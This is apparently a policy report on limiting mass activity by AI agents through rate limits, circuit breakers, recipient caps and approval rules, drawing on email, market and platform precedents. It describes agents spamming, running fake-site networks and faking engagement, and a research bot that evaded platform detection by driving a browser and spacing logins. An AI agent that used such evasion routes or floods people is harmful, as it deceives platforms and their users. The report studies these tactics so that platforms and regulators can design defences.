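| | Spammer buys computers | Spammers hijack a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Emails allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Room above the average legitimate sender | 8 times | 4 times |
| Legitimate senders blocked, by daily volume | 0.62% | 1.56% |
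| Legitimate senders blocked, by hourly volume | 5% | 13% |

The first column allows only eight times the average, even though 2,000 is 33 times 60, because a spammer would buy machines that solve puzzles about four times as fast as the slowest in ordinary use. The hourly figures are worse because many people switched on a computer just before sending several emails, while a spammer's machines could work all day.

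If the British customers were typical, blocking 1.56% of senders would have meant blocking about 4 million of the roughly 260 million computers on the internet. Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring a puzzle for every email would not work unless the gap between good and bad senders were many orders of magnitude wider. According to CircleID, Dwork agreed that hijacked machines had made the idea unusable.

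Supporters suggested requiring a computational puzzle only for the first email to a new contact. This resembles the virus throttle, which limits new connections but not familiar ones. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, accepted that this might change the calculations but said it would bring many complications. Another proposal made the puzzle depend on the sender's reputation. According to CircleID, the proposal's designers noted that when a machine sends email for the first time, there is at least a 95% chance that it is sending spam. Low limits for unknown senders are therefore easier to justify than low limits for everyone, though they still restrict legitimate newcomers.

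### Pauses in financial markets

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell about 9% in roughly 15 minutes and recovered within minutes. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) reports that investors were already nervous about Europe's economy when one firm used an algorithm to sell 75,000 contracts worth more than $4 billion. The contracts, called E-minis, track the value of 500 large American companies. As buyers withdrew, the selling spread to other markets.

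American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow lost 22.6% in a day. The breakers did not trigger in the "flash crash" of 2010. The lowest threshold was a 10% fall, and even that would not have halted trading after 2:30 p.m.

A much smaller safeguard did stop trading in E-minis. Many traders leave instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level, and each of these sales can lower the price enough to trigger the next. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system checked for such chains and paused trading for five seconds if one would move the price too far. During a pause, traders could still place, change and cancel most orders, but the exchange did not carry them out.

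The pause came at 2:45:28, after the E-mini fell 12.75 points in half a second. Over the next three minutes, the E-mini rose by more than 40 points, while many individual shares, which had no such pause, kept falling for minutes. *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010), given by the exchange's executive chairman, credits the pause with helping the recovery. It also mentions that several firms had started buying just before trading stopped. Prices might therefore have recovered without the pause.

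The pause did not stop the original program, which kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. If the pause helped, it was by giving other traders time to offer to buy. Five seconds can be enough when many of those traders are programs, but a committee advising the regulators warned that that might be too short after major news, FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports.

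Uneven coverage caused trouble here too. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares under its own rules, and orders went to other electronic markets that had fewer buyers. Duffy argues that this worsened the fall in those shares. Some shares briefly traded for one cent. In June 2010, regulators approved a rule that halted trading in a share for five minutes on every American market if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

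The market-wide breakers also changed in 2012. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, for another 15 if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. The two shorter halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

### The pull of a nearby threshold

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The breaker closed the market on 4 January and again on 7 January. On 7 January, the index fell 5% in the first twelve minutes of trading, and its loss reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that night.

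The regulator blamed a "magnet effect", according to Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*. If a halt looks likely, someone who plans to sell in the afternoon may sell at once, because a halt would prevent the later sale. That sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which gives others the same reason to sell early.

The timing on 7 January fits this account. The index fell by about 0.4 percentage points per minute before the first halt and by about one point per minute after it. But sellers also had 15 minutes to prepare their orders, and China's currency had just dropped sharply. The regulator said the breaker was not the main cause of the slump.

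*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) found the effect in a mathematical model of a market. As prices approach the threshold, they swing more widely and trading increases, which makes a halt more likely. The paper reports that market data support these predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied Chinese shares that also had individual limits on how far they could rise in a day. The pull of those limits grew as much as six-fold when the whole market neared its breaker, although only a few shares had reached their limits.

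The main evidence against the magnet effect comes from the American trading halts of March 2020. Fear of covid-19 pushed the S&P 500 down 7% on four days that month, and trading stopped each time. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and trading firms, reviewed these events. The index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching the 7% threshold for a halt, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching the next threshold, at 13%. A strong magnet effect should have pulled it the rest of the way. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts instead of rushing to sell.

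Both groups represent businesses that run or use these breakers. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the market's opening, one after a single second, so a rush had little time to build. The evidence makes a strong magnet effect at 7% unlikely in the United States, but it is weak evidence about other designs.

The distance between thresholds may explain much of the difference. After its first halt, the Chinese market was two percentage points from closing until the next day. The American market was six points from a second halt, which would have lasted 15 minutes. American exchanges had earlier set their own thresholds too close together. In October 1997, the Dow fell 4.54% and set off a 30-minute halt. It fell through the next threshold within 24 minutes of reopening, and the market closed for the day. The exchanges then raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%.

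*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in a model that a trading halt triggered by price volatility has a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by a particular price.

### Do these conditions hold for AI agents?

Speed is a poor way to tell harmful agents from useful ones. The virus throttle's settings suited computers that people operated by hand in 2003. Under those settings, an assistant that opened ten plumbers' websites at once would wait about nine seconds for the last one, which is tolerable. A research agent that opened 200 unfamiliar websites at once would fill the queue, and the throttle would cut it off as it would a worm.

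The number of strangers an agent contacts may be a better sign of harm than the number of actions it takes. A coding agent can make thousands of changes to its operator's files without writing to anyone else, while a spam campaign has to reach many people who have never heard from the sender. A limit on new recipients would restrict the spam campaign without affecting the coding agent. WhatsApp's trial cap on messages that get no reply works similarly.

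To prevent abuse, a speed limit must be below the slowest rate at which abuse is still profitable. Spammers in 2004 sent tens of thousands of emails per machine, but Laurie and Clayton had to plan for one who could make a living on 2,000. On Moltbook, the account that published thousands of posts in a minute was easy to distinguish from normal use, but the cryptocurrency campaign that used 136 names was not. If AI makes each fraudulent message more convincing, fraudsters may need to send fewer of them, which would bring their sending rates closer to those of ordinary users.

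A platform can apply a limit to nearly all the agents on it, because its servers handle every post. Reaching that many agents is much harder if each operator has to install the limit. If 90% of operators did so and all agents were equally active, the remaining 10% could still keep up a tenth of the original activity, and the operators most likely to refuse are probably those who most want to flood a site. Limits on one platform can also send agents elsewhere, just as the New York exchange's slowdown sent orders elsewhere.

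A delay helps only if a person or an automatic system can respond before it ends. The virus throttle blocked infected machines automatically, so no one had to step in. The markets needed buyers, who seem to have arrived within five seconds in Chicago in 2010 but did not come within 15 minutes in China. Agents reply to posts so quickly that a person could review them in time only if the platform imposed a pause of minutes or hours, though an automatic check might need only seconds.

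A pause could also give a platform time to warn the agents themselves, and such warnings worked well in the laboratory tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The pause would have to last longer than the gap between an agent's visits to the site, which can be hours.

A breaker that stops all agents from posting on a topic could create a magnet effect, much like a market halt. An operator who saw it coming would have a reason to publish everything at once, and software could do that in seconds. Keeping the trigger secret, as Facebook did with its 2020 circuit breaker, would make the rush harder to time. A daily cap on each account should not create the same effect, because one agent's posts do not use up another's allowance. Combined with the breaker, it would limit how much each account could post before the pause began.

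## Who could enforce limits on agents, and in what form?

Four kinds of business could limit an agent: the company that serves its AI model, the maker of the software that runs it, the platform where it posts, and providers of services such as email and payments. Platforms are usually in the best position because they can count an agent's posts and recipients and refuse further posts.

Most large platforms already have rules for automated accounts, mainly about whom an account may contact and whether it must be labelled. These rules constrain developers who use a platform's official tools much more than programs that pose as ordinary users. Most laws on automated accounts require disclosure but don't limit speed or reach.

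### The company that serves the model

Many agents send a request to a model company's servers each time they choose their next step. The company can limit the number of requests, the amount of text and the spending, and refuse requests that exceed those limits. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes such limits for the Claude models. They apply to a whole organisation, so running more agents within it doesn't raise them. New customers may start with lower limits, and the lowest standard tier has a spending cap of $500 a month.

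These limits are too high to restrict posting much. On the lowest standard tier, an organisation can send 4,000 requests a minute to each of the newest models. The Moltbook account that published 4,999 posts in a minute would have needed only about a quarter more than that, even if a model had written each post in a separate request.

The spending cap could matter sooner. Suppose a post takes 100 tokens, the pieces of text that models process, and a million output tokens cost $5. Ignoring the cost of input, a $500 monthly cap would allow a million posts. An agent that wrote 4,000 posts a minute would reach the cap in about four hours.

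But the amount of text a model writes is a poor measure of how many people it reaches. A coding agent can use millions of tokens without contacting anyone, while an operator can ask a model for one fraudulent message and send it to 10,000 people with a simple script. The company providing the model can see its request to use an email tool, but the operator's software carries out the request, and a single address may belong to a long mailing list.

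A model company can also forbid certain uses. Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic has banned customers from using Claude to build networks of fake sites that sway AI answers (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). The ban targets deception rather than volume. The same update took automated publishing off the company's list of high-risk uses (Southern, 2026, *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*).

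None of this applies to openly released models, because anyone can download one and run it on their own hardware. An operator can also split the work among several companies. Limits set by model providers therefore matter most for abuse that needs a model only a few companies offer, and spam rarely needs such a model.

### The software that runs the agent

The software around the model handles every action an agent takes on any platform before it happens. So it could count how many strangers the agent had written to that day across email, X and WhatsApp combined, which none of those services could do alone.

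Someone who runs an agent on their own computer can usually change or delete the limits in its software. Hosted software is harder to alter. Blotato, whose service lets agents post to social networks, allows 25 posts per TikTok account in any 24 hours, and TikTok's own limits also apply, according to Blotato's *The Social Media Automation Rulebook for AI Agents 2026* (2026). But a customer who wants to post more can add accounts or switch to another tool. Limits in agent software are therefore mostly useful against accidents, when an agent floods people its owner never meant to bother.

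### The platform

A platform's limits apply to agents that run on downloaded models as well as commercial ones, because every post passes through the platform's servers. Even an encrypted service that cannot read messages can count them.

A platform misses activity on other platforms. If an operator posts a claim 50 times on each of ten platforms, each counts only 50 of the 500 posts. If someone copies a post from X into a WhatsApp group, WhatsApp treats it as new.

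*Addressing AI Bot Swarms in 6G-Era Digital Ecosystems*, a post on the European Commission discussion site Futurium, argues that several platforms may each notice something odd about a swarm of agents but have no shared mechanism to stop its campaign. It also argues that current systems cannot control a mass action as it happens, so thousands of messages go out before anyone responds. That overstates the problem, because a server that enforces a rate limit refuses excess messages as they arrive. The stronger point is that a rate limit does not check a message's purpose, so a campaign that stays under the limit can continue.

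### Email, phone and payment services

Email can be controlled by both the provider that sends a message and the one that receives it. An agent's operator can avoid the sending provider by running a mail server, but can't avoid the receiving one. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail users to prove which domain the mail comes from and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. A rule based on complaints restricts unwanted mail more than wanted mail, but people can complain only after some of the mail has arrived. Phone companies can similarly count calls and block numbers that people report.

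Payment companies know little about what an agent posts, but they may be able to connect accounts that look unrelated. If one card pays for 50 advertising accounts, the card issuer can cap their combined spending. Spending caps would restrict paid reach and purchases of accounts or phone numbers. They would not affect free posts, and operators can avoid them by paying in cryptocurrency, which many sellers accept.

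### Actions per hour

The standard way to enforce a rate limit is a *token bucket*. The tokens here are permits to act and have nothing to do with the text that models process. Suppose an account's bucket holds up to ten permits, each post uses one, and the server adds a new one every six minutes until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, the server refuses or delays the next post. In general:

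most posts in a period = size of bucket + refill rate × length of period

A nominal limit of ten posts an hour can allow twice that many in the busiest hour. An agent that has been idle can publish ten posts at once and then one every six minutes, for a total of 20 in the first hour (10 + 10) and 250 in the first day (10 + 240).

A counter that resets every hour is worse at stopping bursts than a token bucket, because an agent could publish ten posts at 12:59 and ten more at 1:00. Shrinking the bucket to one permit would prevent bursts, but the agent could still publish 241 posts in the first day. Anthropic uses token buckets and notes that a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one a second.

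This kind of limit restricts floods of posts, comments or votes from a few busy accounts, but not relaying by many accounts. It also treats a post that nobody reads the same as one that goes to a million followers.

### Recipients and shared totals

For direct messages, an operator's reach is a product:

people contacted per day = agents × messages per agent × recipients per message

An operator who is limited on one of these can still increase the others. The table is for an operator with 88 agents, the average on Moltbook, and assumes that no two messages go to the same person.

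| Limits in force | Most people the operator can contact in a day |
|---|---|
| 250 messages per agent, 100 recipients per message | 2,200,000 |
| 250 messages per agent, 5 recipients per message | 110,000 |
| 250 messages shared by all agents, 5 recipients per message | 1,250 |
| 250 recipients shared by all agents | 250 |

A cap on recipients per message also restricts relaying. A total cap shared by all of an operator's agents does more to limit flooding and faked engagement through many agents, if identity checks can link those agents to the operator.

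WhatsApp applies a limit like the one in the last row to businesses that use its official messaging service. Meta's *Messaging Limits* defines it as the number of different people a business can message in any 24 hours, not counting customers in an open service conversation. Until October 2025, each of a business's phone numbers had its own limit. Now all the numbers in a business's account share one, initially set to the highest limit among them, according to Meta's *Upcoming changes to messaging limits*. For a business with five numbers that could each reach 100,000 people a day, the total would have fallen from 500,000 to 100,000.

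This change removed the benefit of adding phone numbers. But an operator who can register several businesses could still get several allowances, and the limit does not cover a bot that runs an ordinary personal account.

### A pause when activity grows unusually fast

A circuit breaker reacts to growth, so it can restrict relaying even when no single account is especially active. A gentler version can slow growth without stopping everything at once. Anthropic's ramp limit, for example, caps how fast a customer's use of a model can grow. Each minute, the customer may use as much as in their busiest recent minute, plus a fixed amount.

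Suppose a platform applied this rule to posts about one claim, with a recent peak of 100 a minute and a step of 50. It would allow 150 posts in the first minute, 200 in the second and 250 in the third. Without the rule, a burst that doubled every minute would have produced 200, 400 and 800. But after an hour the limit would reach 3,100 posts a minute, so the rule delays a burst long enough for an automatic check but perhaps not for a human one.

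Operators would have less reason to rush than before a complete halt, since posting never stops. But they could build up slowly and never reach the limit. The cryptocurrency campaign on Moltbook might well have gone unnoticed.

### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve mass actions brings back some of the hesitation that agents lack. Two platforms go further and require a human choice for every post. According to Blotato, TikTok users must choose the privacy setting by hand each time an app posts for them, and Pinterest users must pick each item that an app schedules.

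If a reviewer takes 30 seconds per post, they can approve 960 posts in an eight-hour day. Requiring approval would therefore limit a flood of separate posts, but not a single message to 10,000 people, which needs only one approval. For messages, the approval requirement should depend on the total number of recipients that day. Otherwise an agent that needs approval to write to 100 people could write to 99 at a time.

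Requiring the owner's approval protects against an agent that misunderstands its owner, but an owner who wants to send spam will approve it or have a program click the approval button.

### What large platforms allow

X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, allow automated posts but forbid unsolicited automated replies and messages. A bot may reply only to people who have invited contact, for example by writing to it first, and only once per interaction. X's developer guidelines also prohibit duplicate apps that get around limits. The table compares X's rules with those of two other platforms, as Blotato recorded them in October 2026.

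| | X | Reddit | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | Allowed, but not duplicates across accounts | App needs approval | App needs approval, and user sets privacy for each post |
| Replies | By invitation, and AI bots need written approval | App needs approval | Depends on region |
| Likes or votes | Banned | A person must decide each vote | Banned |
| Label | "Automated", with the operator named | "App" | Required for realistic AI-made scenes or people |

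The bans on automated likes and votes target faked engagement, and the invitation rule targets unsolicited messages. The rules on relaying posts are looser. X allows automated reposts for information or entertainment and forbids "bulk, aggressive, or spammy" ones, but doesn't give a maximum number.

Blotato, a company that sells posting software, compared the written rules of ten platforms. It found none that clearly let an agent reply to or message someone unless the platform had approved it or the recipient had acted first. Five let an agent publish without the owner choosing each post. Blotato tested nothing on live accounts, so its comparison doesn't show which rules the platforms enforce.

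X enforces some of its rules automatically. Since February 2026, its *API*, the official connection for outside programs, has blocked automated replies unless the post's author mentioned or quoted the replying account (PiunikaWeb, 2026). In April, X also removed liking and following from its standard developer plans.

Labels alone do not limit agents, though they can make agents easier to count or filter. Some platforms restrict the reach of AI-made content. In August 2026, Snapchat stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos in its short-video feed, according to *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* (Gupta, 2026). That limit depends on how a video was made, so it would not affect an agent that mass-posts videos made by people.

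### A test of eight platforms

A program can avoid a platform's API limits by not using the API. For *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024), Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues wrote a program that opened a web browser, logged in and clicked the buttons as a person would. They chose this method because platforms monitor their APIs and limit how fast programs can use them. They opened the accounts by hand and used OpenAI models to generate text and images.

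The program eventually posted on all eight platforms. X, LinkedIn and Mastodon took no action, although the program broke their rules. Reddit also took no action, but the program posted only in its own private community there and broke no rule. TikTok set the most puzzles to check that the user was human, and the researchers reduced the number by spacing logins one to two hours apart. Facebook and Instagram each suspended three accounts before the fourth succeeded. Threads, which uses Instagram accounts, asked for a phone number once and then let the program continue.

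The researchers checked their bots' posts from 10 June to 31 July 2024 and found that no platform had flagged or removed any of them. Meta did issue six suspensions, so their conclusion that every platform failed to detect the bots is too strong. But an operator who can open another account loses little from a suspension.

For ethical reasons, the posts contained little more than the word "test", and the bots did not reply to, like or message anyone. The experiment therefore shows that a quiet automated account could survive, but not whether one could publish thousands of posts unnoticed. Meta suspended bots soon after several logins in a row, so the researchers suspect that this frequency led to their detection. If so, detection works partly as an unofficial rate limit, because bots have to slow down to avoid suspension.

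X and Reddit have both since added checks. In October 2026, X introduced a check of whether a person runs a suspicious profile (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). Reddit announced in March that it would ask some accounts to prove they were human (PPC Land, 2026). Unusually fast posting is one of the triggers, according to Biometric Update. On 31 March, Reddit also began putting an "App" label on the profiles of permitted bots (Help Net Security, 2026, *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*). No one appears to have repeated the eight-platform test since these changes.

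Reddit is also closing its public API. It stopped taking new requests for access on 31 October 2026, and apps that have not registered or responded to the company will start to lose access on 12 January 2027. The rest will lose it in March unless they have moved to Reddit's developer platform or signed an agreement (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*). About 14,000 apps have registered. The closure should make cooperative bots easier to count and limit, but it gives other bots more reason to imitate a person in a browser.

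### Laws in force

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to a general duty to control harmful amplification. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess serious risks from their services and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These risks include automated exploitation and the rapid, wide spread of illegal content. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. A platform could meet this duty partly with rate limits or circuit breakers, but the law does not require either or set numerical limits.

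In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly because users could buy a blue "verified" tick without X meaningfully checking who they were. The decision concerned how accounts appear to other users and did not address how much they post.

Several other laws require disclosure. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems so that people dealing with them directly know they are AI, unless that is obvious. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. A California law from 2019 bans bots that hide what they are in order to deceive people into a purchase or influence their vote. None of these three rules limits how many messages an agent can send if it identifies itself.

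American law limits automation in some narrow areas, including phone calls. Callers need a person's consent before making most calls with an artificial or recorded voice, and in 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that this rule covers AI-generated voices. Consent rules directly restrict unsolicited mass contact, much like X's rule on replies.

The other area is ticket sales, where the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 makes it illegal to get around the controls that sellers use to enforce purchase limits. In August 2025, the Federal Trade Commission sued a broker that it accused of using thousands of accounts to exceed Ticketmaster's limits. A similar law for AI agents could make it illegal to use multiple accounts to evade a platform's cap. Legislators would not have to choose the cap, but prosecutors would still have to find the operator, who may be abroad.

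### Proposals for agents

Proposals for agents mostly focus on identifying them. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, have been working since 2025 on a way for bots to sign their requests to websites. A site could then count one service's requests together even if they arrived from thousands of addresses. Like the registered identifiers described earlier, signatures would not restrain bots that didn't use them.

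The AI governance researcher Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a wider set of tools in 2025. Besides identifiers, these include separate channels for agents' traffic and ways to undo agents' actions. Separate channels would let a site slow or pause agents without affecting people. Undoing could work for fake votes or a flood of form submissions, but it cannot make people forget a message they have read.

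The defences that Schroeder and colleagues propose against AI swarms also rely mainly on detection and identity checks. None of these proposals sets a speed limit. The closest is a separate channel that a site could slow, but the site would still have to choose the limit itself.

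## What would limits cost legitimate users?

In April 2023, Twitter began limiting automated posts, and some public agencies could no longer post all their tornado, tsunami and subway alerts. Twitter soon exempted many of these agencies, and most had other ways to reach people. But the disruption showed that caps on automated accounts can block useful services, which may post as fast as spammers in an emergency. Exemptions can help, but someone has to decide which accounts should get them.

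### The alerts that Twitter's limit blocked

The limit was part of a new price list for Twitter's API. A free account could make 1,500 posts a month and a $100 plan allowed 3,000, according to Mass Transit's *MTA assessing options for service alerts after Twitter retracts API stance* (2023). Axios' *Twitter changes curbs automated Central Ohio weather alerts* (2023) reports that businesses and large projects that needed more would pay at least $42,000 a month. Twitter seems to have cared more about raising revenue than reducing spam, but the free plan still worked as a rate limit. Forecasters understood it to mean about 50 automated posts in 24 hours.

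The US National Weather Service had automatically posted warnings of tornadoes, severe thunderstorms and flash floods on Twitter since 2014, according to Climate Home News (2023). On 15 April 2023, at least five of its regional accounts announced that they could no longer post every warning automatically (Gizmodo, *Multiple National Weather Service accounts lost API access*, 2023). The office that covers Philadelphia had come close to 50 posts during a tornado outbreak two weeks earlier. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tornado, flood warnings might be delayed on Twitter* (2023), one of its lead meteorologists estimates that the remnants of Hurricane Ida in 2021 would have pushed it well past 50. Forecasters could still post by hand, but they would have to put each warning together during an emergency.

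Twitter also blocked some of the National Tsunami Warning Center's automatic posts, then restored its access about a day later (Gizmodo's *Twitter suspended, then unsuspended, API access for National Tsunami Warning account* (2023)). San Francisco's BART got its train delay alerts back within hours, according to Gizmodo's *San Francisco’s BART lost API access and then got it back* (2023).

New York's transit agency, the MTA, waited longer. After losing access twice in two weeks, it stopped posting service alerts on 27 April because "the reliability of the platform can no longer be guaranteed" (MTA, 2023). Its officials had estimated that access could cost up to $50,000 a month. On 2 May, Twitter gave free access to "verified gov or publicly owned services" for weather, transport and emergency alerts (Ortutay, 2023, *Elon Musk reverses course on charging governments $50,000*). The MTA resumed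 its alerts two days later.

That wording apparently left out the Spotter Network, a non-government service that relays reports from storm spotters. The network had stopped posting in April and said it could never afford the fee, according to Gizmodo's *The storm-tracking Spotter Network says Twitter’s preventing it from posting* (2023).

Two months after the exemption, British Columbia's road-information account hit a new temporary limit on posts during wildfire evacuations and could not post for a little over an hour, according to the Prince George Citizen's *B.C. government hit tweet limit amid wildfire evacuations* (2023). Twitter was also limiting how many posts each account could read. The weather office in Boulder, Colorado, could not see most of the storm reports people sent it, and The Spokesman-Review reports that a firefighters' union could not view any posts for 14 hours while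 wildfires burned near its district.

These accounts contain no reports of anyone being harmed. The weather service treated Twitter as a supplement to its website and radio broadcasts, and the MTA had its own apps, emails and text messages. But no agency seems to have counted the alerts that went missing or arrived late.

### Urgent messages come in bursts

A daily cap is hard on alert services because emergencies are spread unevenly over time. Suppose a weather office posts five warnings on each of 29 quiet days and 150 on one stormy day. Its 295 posts would use about a fifth of a monthly allowance of 1,500, but the stormy day's posts would be three times a daily cap of 50.

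A monthly cap would let all 295 through, but it would also let a spammer publish 1,500 posts in an hour. A service that used up its allowance early could be unable to post for weeks. That could happen under X's later price plans, which, according to heise online's *Usage-based instead of flat rate*, cut off access for the rest of the month once an account reached its cap.

Circuit breakers have a similar problem, because a real earthquake and a convincing hoax can both set off a sudden rush of posts. A half-hour pause would do little damage to celebrity news but could make a tornado warning useless. Slower sharing also has a downside outside emergencies, since the Facebook users who saw no reshares knew less about the news.

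### The operators who obey

X's current rules are much stricter for developers who use the API than for those who avoid it. Since April 2026, developers on standard plans have paid 1.5 cents for each automated post and 20 cents for one with a link, according to the Japanese version of X's changelog (*変更履歴*). A volunteer group that posted 150 storm reports with links in one day would pay $30, while a spammer would pay nothing to post through a program that controls a web browser, which X forbids.

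The reply limit that X introduced in February 2026 also exempts customers on its Enterprise plan. That plan costs roughly $42,000 a month, according to OpenTweet (2026), a company that sells posting software. Most small developers therefore have to obey a limit that large companies can pay to avoid.

X's head of product later announced that the company had removed 42,000 accounts for using chatbots to automate replies, according to Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*. OpenTweet dates the removals to 9 April, more than six weeks after the reply limit began. The limit hadn't ended automated replies, though it may have prevented many. One spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months as X blocked each one, which an honest developer would have no reason to do.

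Suppose 900 honest accounts and 100 abusive ones each want to make 100 posts a day, and a platform caps each account at 50. If everyone complies, the cap stops 45,000 honest posts and 5,000 abusive ones. If 80 of the abusive accounts evade the cap, it stops only 1,000 abusive posts but still stops 45,000 honest ones.

A higher cap would usually work better, because most honest accounts post much less than abusive ones, as British email data from 2004 showed. The burden falls mainly on the few honest operators who need to send a lot.

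### Automation that works against abuse

Some of those operators are trying to stop abuse. A program that corrects false claims usually replies to people who have not asked to hear from it, so X's reply limit would block it along with the spam. A reader could still summon it by mentioning it, but the correction would then answer the reader's question instead of appearing directly under the false post. X also lets approved AI programs draft Community Notes, which add context to posts, but users must rate a note helpful before everyone sees it.

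Reach caps could also delay security notices. With a cap of 250 new recipients a day, a company would need 40 days to warn 10,000 people that someone had stolen their passwords.

A cap that slows attackers and defenders equally need not help the attackers. Suppose a false claim reaches 1,000 new people an hour, and a program starts correcting it an hour later at the same rate. From then on, 1,000 people will have seen the claim but not the correction. If a cap holds both to 100 an hour, that number falls to 100. But if the cap slows only the correction, the number grows by 900 every hour. Defensive programs therefore need higher limits mainly where attackers can evade the ordinary ones.

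### Free speech and neutral limits

In the United States, the First Amendment restricts government regulation of speech, but platforms can set their own limits. The legal argument is therefore about caps required by law.

In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), Lamo and Calo urge caution about laws that would force bots to identify themselves. They argue that a rule for all bots, adopted because of commercial and political abuse, would also burden bots that inform, entertain or criticise. They give the example of a bot that could reply to every mention on Twitter of a disputed *Star Wars* scene, which no person could do. They do not discuss volume caps, but a cap would restrict this ability. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that bots often carry the speech of real people, which the Constitution protects even when software processes it.

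Frischmann and Benesch reply that governments may restrict the time, place and manner of speech if the restrictions ignore its content. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a New York City rule that made performers at public concerts use the city's sound system and technician so the city could control the volume. Such a rule must also be narrowly aimed at a significant public interest and leave people other good ways to communicate. A cap on automated messages could easily ignore content, because no official would have to judge whether a message was true.

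It is uncertain whether courts would accept this. Frischmann and Benesch acknowledge that under prevailing views, which they think are mistaken, a law requiring friction would face the strictest test and probably fail. They also cite the legal scholar Ellen Goodman, who doubted that even content-neutral measures in a proposed federal law would survive a challenge. A cap low enough to block storm warnings would also have trouble meeting the second condition.

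Exempting those warnings could create a new legal problem. In *Police Department of Chicago v. Mosley* (1972), which the First Amendment Encyclopedia discusses, the Court struck down a ban on picketing near schools because it exempted labour disputes. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), it applied the strictest test to a town's sign rules because they treated political, ideological and event signs differently. A law that capped automated posts but exempted those about the weather would also treat speech differently based on its subject. Exempting certain public agencies might be safer. So might allowing every account larger bursts of posts, although spammers could use that allowance too.

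A rule that ignores content can still affect some speakers more than others. Twitter's retweet prompt, for example, reduced retweets of liberal outlets more than those of conservative outlets.

### Exemptions for verified services

A platform that offers an exemption has to check who operates each account, define which messages qualify, and make sure the exemption works before a disaster. X's rules could confuse an agency trying to prepare. X requires an Enterprise plan for government use in its developer guidelines, but it also gives free access to what it calls Public Utility apps. PiunikaWeb reports that these apps are also exempt from the 2026 reply limit. A county flood office would need to find out which rule applies to it before a flood.

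An exemption for governments can also give them an advantage over their critics. A ministry could publish propaganda at full speed through an account meant for emergencies, while opposition groups stayed under the cap. Anyone who broke into an exempt account could send false warnings just as fast. A high cap is safer than no cap, and a platform could set it at several times the agency's volume on its busiest day. Publishing the list of exempt accounts would let outsiders see who benefits.

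### Limits that rise with good conduct

A platform that rewards good conduct might measure it by complaints, which people can file to silence an opponent. The Knight essay describes organised abuse of platforms' reporting systems against Muslim civil rights leaders, democracy activists in Vietnam and Black Lives Matter activists. If complaints also lowered an account's reach cap, such a campaign could succeed without getting anyone banned.

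Counting replies would reward messages that people want, but an operator with 88 agents could have them reply to one another unless the platform could tell they were linked. Newcomers also need time to earn trust under any system based on past conduct. A volunteer group that forms after an earthquake has no record but may need a high limit on its first day.

### Appeals

Appeals need staff who can respond quickly. X reinstated one user it had wrongly flagged as spam about 12 hours after the user asked for a review, according to Search Engine Journal. That is quick for most people but far too slow for a tornado warning, so emergency services need their limits settled in advance.

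Spammers can appeal too, and software can write their appeals. If 5% of the 42,000 accounts that X removed had appealed, and each case had taken ten minutes, staff would have needed 350 hours to review them. A platform could save time by asking people to prove who they are, but the Knight essay warns that this could expose people who depend on anonymity, including journalists and victims of domestic violence. Letting an account keep posting at a low rate during its appeal would reduce the damage from a mistake without giving a spammer much reach.

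### Comparing harm avoided with activity lost

A regulator or platform could weigh a limit like this:

net benefit = (harmful messages prevented × average harm) − (useful messages lost × average value) − running costs

Suppose a cap stops 10,000 scam messages and 500 useful ones, and costs little to run. The cap is worthwhile unless the average useful message is worth more than 20 times the harm of the average scam message. Averages are reasonable for newsletters and advertisements, but a single late tsunami warning could matter more than all the other messages combined. Urgent messages therefore need a separate record of how many minutes the cap delayed each one.

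A platform can estimate part of a cap's effect on legitimate users before enforcing it. For a month, it could record which posts the cap would have blocked, without blocking them, and have reviewers sort a random sample into harmful and useful. This test cannot show how many abusers would evade the cap or how many honest operators would manage with fewer posts. To learn this, the platform could apply the cap to randomly selected operators, excluding emergency services, and compare them with the rest.

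Most available figures measure volume. WhatsApp has published the fall in forwards, Twitter the fall in retweets, and X the number of accounts it removed. arXiv counts submissions and support tickets, which are a poor measure of how many good papers its cap delays. Harm per message is largely unknown outside fraud, where investigators can at least add up what victims lost.

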